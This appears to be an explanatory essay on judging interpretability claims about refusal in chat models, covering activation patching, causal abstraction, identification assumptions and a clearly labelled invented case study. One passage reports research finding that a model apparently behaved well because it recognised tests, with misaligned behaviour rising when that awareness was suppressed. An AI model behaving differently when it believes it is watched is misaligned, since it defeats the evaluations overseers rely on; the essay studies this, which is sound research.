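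Testing many candidates also makes a false positive more likely. If a researcher tests 20 groups of heads that have no effect, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. Shi and colleagues correct for this by dividing the significance level by the number of edges tested. Retesting the selected group on new prompts also works, and gives a less inflated estimate of its effect.

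An interval does not allow for labelling errors, or for other kinds of prompt, such as the same requests inside a story.

### Useful effects or matching variables

Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) states the behaviour-first position most clearly. In it, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal.

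Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with few active units. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. The team learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

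Its main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This showed them that the original result was unreliable, even without a full account of the mechanism.

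But the Google DeepMind team points out that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have created the bad behaviour, though the team doubts that this happened. One way to check would be to subtract the direction in situations that the model doesn't take for tests. If misaligned behaviour rises there too, the intervention does more than remove the model's awareness of being tested.

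The team also accepts explanations as a goal, provided that they make predictions that could fail. For example, the claim that a single direction mediates refusal predicts that removing the direction will stop refusals. Removing it is a fair test of whether the direction matters, but finding out what it represents requires an experiment in which rival explanations predict different results, such as the one in which Zhao and colleagues added the harm question to requests.

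Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat an explanation as a simple algorithm and ask whether the network's internal variables behave as the algorithm's do. Matching outputs is not enough, because two systems can give the same answer to every input but compute it differently.

Their test uses activation patching, which they call an interchange intervention. Researchers copy internal values from the model's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base), make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compare the model's output with the algorithm's.

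In one example, the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results:

| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: △△ △□ | Yes | No | No |
| Source: □△ △△ | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the first result taken from the source | No | No | Yes |

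Both original answers are "No", but the algorithm predicts "Yes" after the swap. If swapping the corresponding neurons also makes the network answer "Yes", this is good evidence that those neurons hold the outcome of the first comparison, because copying the source's answer would have produced "No".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source inputs are always the same, this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy and tests nothing inside the network.

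The same idea would work for refusal. Suppose the explanation is that a model refuses only when it detects both a dangerous subject and a request for instructions. The base prompt could ask for the history of explosives, and the source prompt could ask for instructions on baking bread. The model refuses neither. Copying the "request for instructions" variable from the source run into the base run should then produce a refusal. A component that merely carried the decision to refuse could not pass this test, because neither run contains such a decision to copy.

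Supporters of behavioural and internal criteria disagree less about scores than one might expect. Interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs, so it can be a behavioural criterion if researchers label full replies. Geiger and colleagues also allow logit difference and KL divergence as measures of approximate agreement, and accept that the right measure depends on the situation. But they require the explanation to predict the effects of interventions on its internal variables.

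In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the more demanding goal of understanding networks completely, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it easier to work out what is going on. Gao and colleagues test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages over all the model's pretraining data, which is stricter than averaging over prompts for one task. Gao concedes that this test is still weaker than causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and check that the behaviour persists.

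Someone deciding whether a safeguard works should base the final judgement on the behavioural criterion, because a shift in token scores protects nobody if the replies and actions stay the same. That criterion is not enough to establish why the safeguard works, since an incorrect explanation can correctly predict replies to familiar prompts and then fail on a new jailbreak.

### Stating the assumptions

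Even a good result under every criterion depends on assumptions about the experiment. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state these assumptions. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A validation score measures what changed after an intervention, while identification concerns the conditions under which that change shows that the proposed mechanism was the cause.

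For activation patching, they name three assumptions:

- The proposed components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- The score reflects the property that the claim is about.

The choice between behavioural and internal criteria arises when a researcher decides what to measure. A researcher who measures the logit difference between "I" and "Sure" and then writes about refusal has assumed that this difference tracks refusal, and can test the assumption by reading a sample of the model's replies.

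Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature can show that the feature affects behaviour, but not that it is a basic unit of the model's computation. High interchange accuracy may be coincidental if researchers used an optimiser to search for the variables. If ablating a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still store the information in a more distributed form.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, authors should number the assumptions, test each important one or describe what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu borrow this practice from econometrics, where researchers routinely debate such assumptions openly.

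Their evidence that the field needs this is mixed. In an audit of ten papers, they found no section devoted to identification assumptions, and judged that five papers treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two. In a second audit of 30 papers, 19 to 26 did the same, depending on how disagreements between the two coders were resolved. But the coders saw only abstracts and details such as title and venue, so this audit can't establish what the main texts contain. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26.

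One of their examples is unfair. They write that the researchers who found the circuit for the Mary and John sentences never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, but those researchers had reported backup heads.

The recommendation is still sound. Lin and Liu recognise that assumption sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist. It would also help if authors said which way the result would be biased if each assumption failed. For example, if patching a component activates a backup, the measured fall in refusals understates what the patched component normally contributes.

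### An invented case

The model, heads and figures in this example are invented. Researchers believe that six attention heads cause a chat model to refuse harmful requests. They found the heads using 100 direct requests, each matched with a harmless request on the same subject. Before testing them on new prompts, they write down three predictions:

- Replacing the heads' activations with those from matched harmless requests will lower the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points.
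- The reverse swap will make the model refuse at least half of the harmless requests.
- Swapping the heads' activations between harmless requests will change the first-token distribution by less than 0.1 nats of KL, on average.

The researchers use greedy decoding and 200 new pairs of requests. Two annotators label the replies without knowing the condition, and a third settles disagreements. For comparison, the researchers also patch six random heads from similar layers. The logit difference is the score for "I" minus the score for "Sure" at the first token.

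| Test | No patching | Six proposed heads | Six random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: logit difference | 6.0 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Harmful requests: refusals, human labels | 192 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Harmful requests: refusals, phrase matching | 188 of 200 | 116 of 200 | 187 of 200 |
| Same requests inside a story: refusals, human labels | 170 of 200 | 163 of 200 | 169 of 200 |
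| Harmless requests, reverse swap: logit difference | −5.0 | −0.5 | −4.9 |
| Harmless requests, reverse swap: refusals, human labels | 4 of 200 | 11 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Harmless requests, harmless swap: KL in nats | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Judged by the logit difference, the heads appear important. Patching them lowers it by 70 per cent on harmful requests, and none of 99 further random groups lowers it as much. However, the size of the effect depends on the denominator. The patch closes only 38 per cent of the 11-point gap between harmful requests (6.0) and harmless ones (−5.0). Barez and colleagues use the first calculation for necessity and the second for what they call counterfactual effect recovery, so the researchers should report the raw values along with either percentage.

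The replies change less. Patching stops 44 refusals and causes two new ones, a net fall of 21 percentage points (95 per cent interval 15 to 27). The first prediction failed, because even the top of the interval is far below 50. Six of the replies that stopped being refusals are incoherent, and the fall would be 18 points if they were not counted.

Phrase matching gives a fall of 36 points. The annotators found at least 34 refusals without a stock phrase among the patched replies, so part of the heads' effect is on how the model words a refusal. The result would have looked much stronger in a paper that reported only the logit difference and phrase matching.

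The second prediction fails by a wider margin. The reverse swap closes 41 per cent of the gap in logit difference, but refusals of harmless requests rise only from 2 to 5.5 per cent. On average, the logit difference moves most of the way to zero but does not cross it, so the model usually still answers.

The third prediction holds, but it also holds for the random heads, so the low KL is not evidence that the proposed heads play a role in refusal.

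When the harmful requests appear inside a story, refusals fall by 3.5 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 7.5. The heads may have little or no effect there, but an effect as large as on direct requests is very unlikely.

The researchers therefore can't call the six heads "the cause of refusal" or "the refusal circuit". Nor can they say that the heads represent harmfulness, because they ran no interchange test in which harmfulness and the decision to refuse would predict different outputs. Backup components might explain why most refusals survived, but they did not test for those either. The strongest claim that the numbers allow is:

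> In this model, under greedy decoding, six attention heads contribute to the refusal of direct harmful requests like those tested. Replacing their activations with those from matched harmless requests lowered the refusal rate by 21 percentage points (95 per cent interval 15 to 27), compared with 1 point for a group of random heads. Part of this drop came from incoherent replies. The heads were not sufficient to cause refusal of most harmless requests. We found no clear effect on requests placed inside a story. If patching activated backup components, these figures understate the heads' normal contribution.
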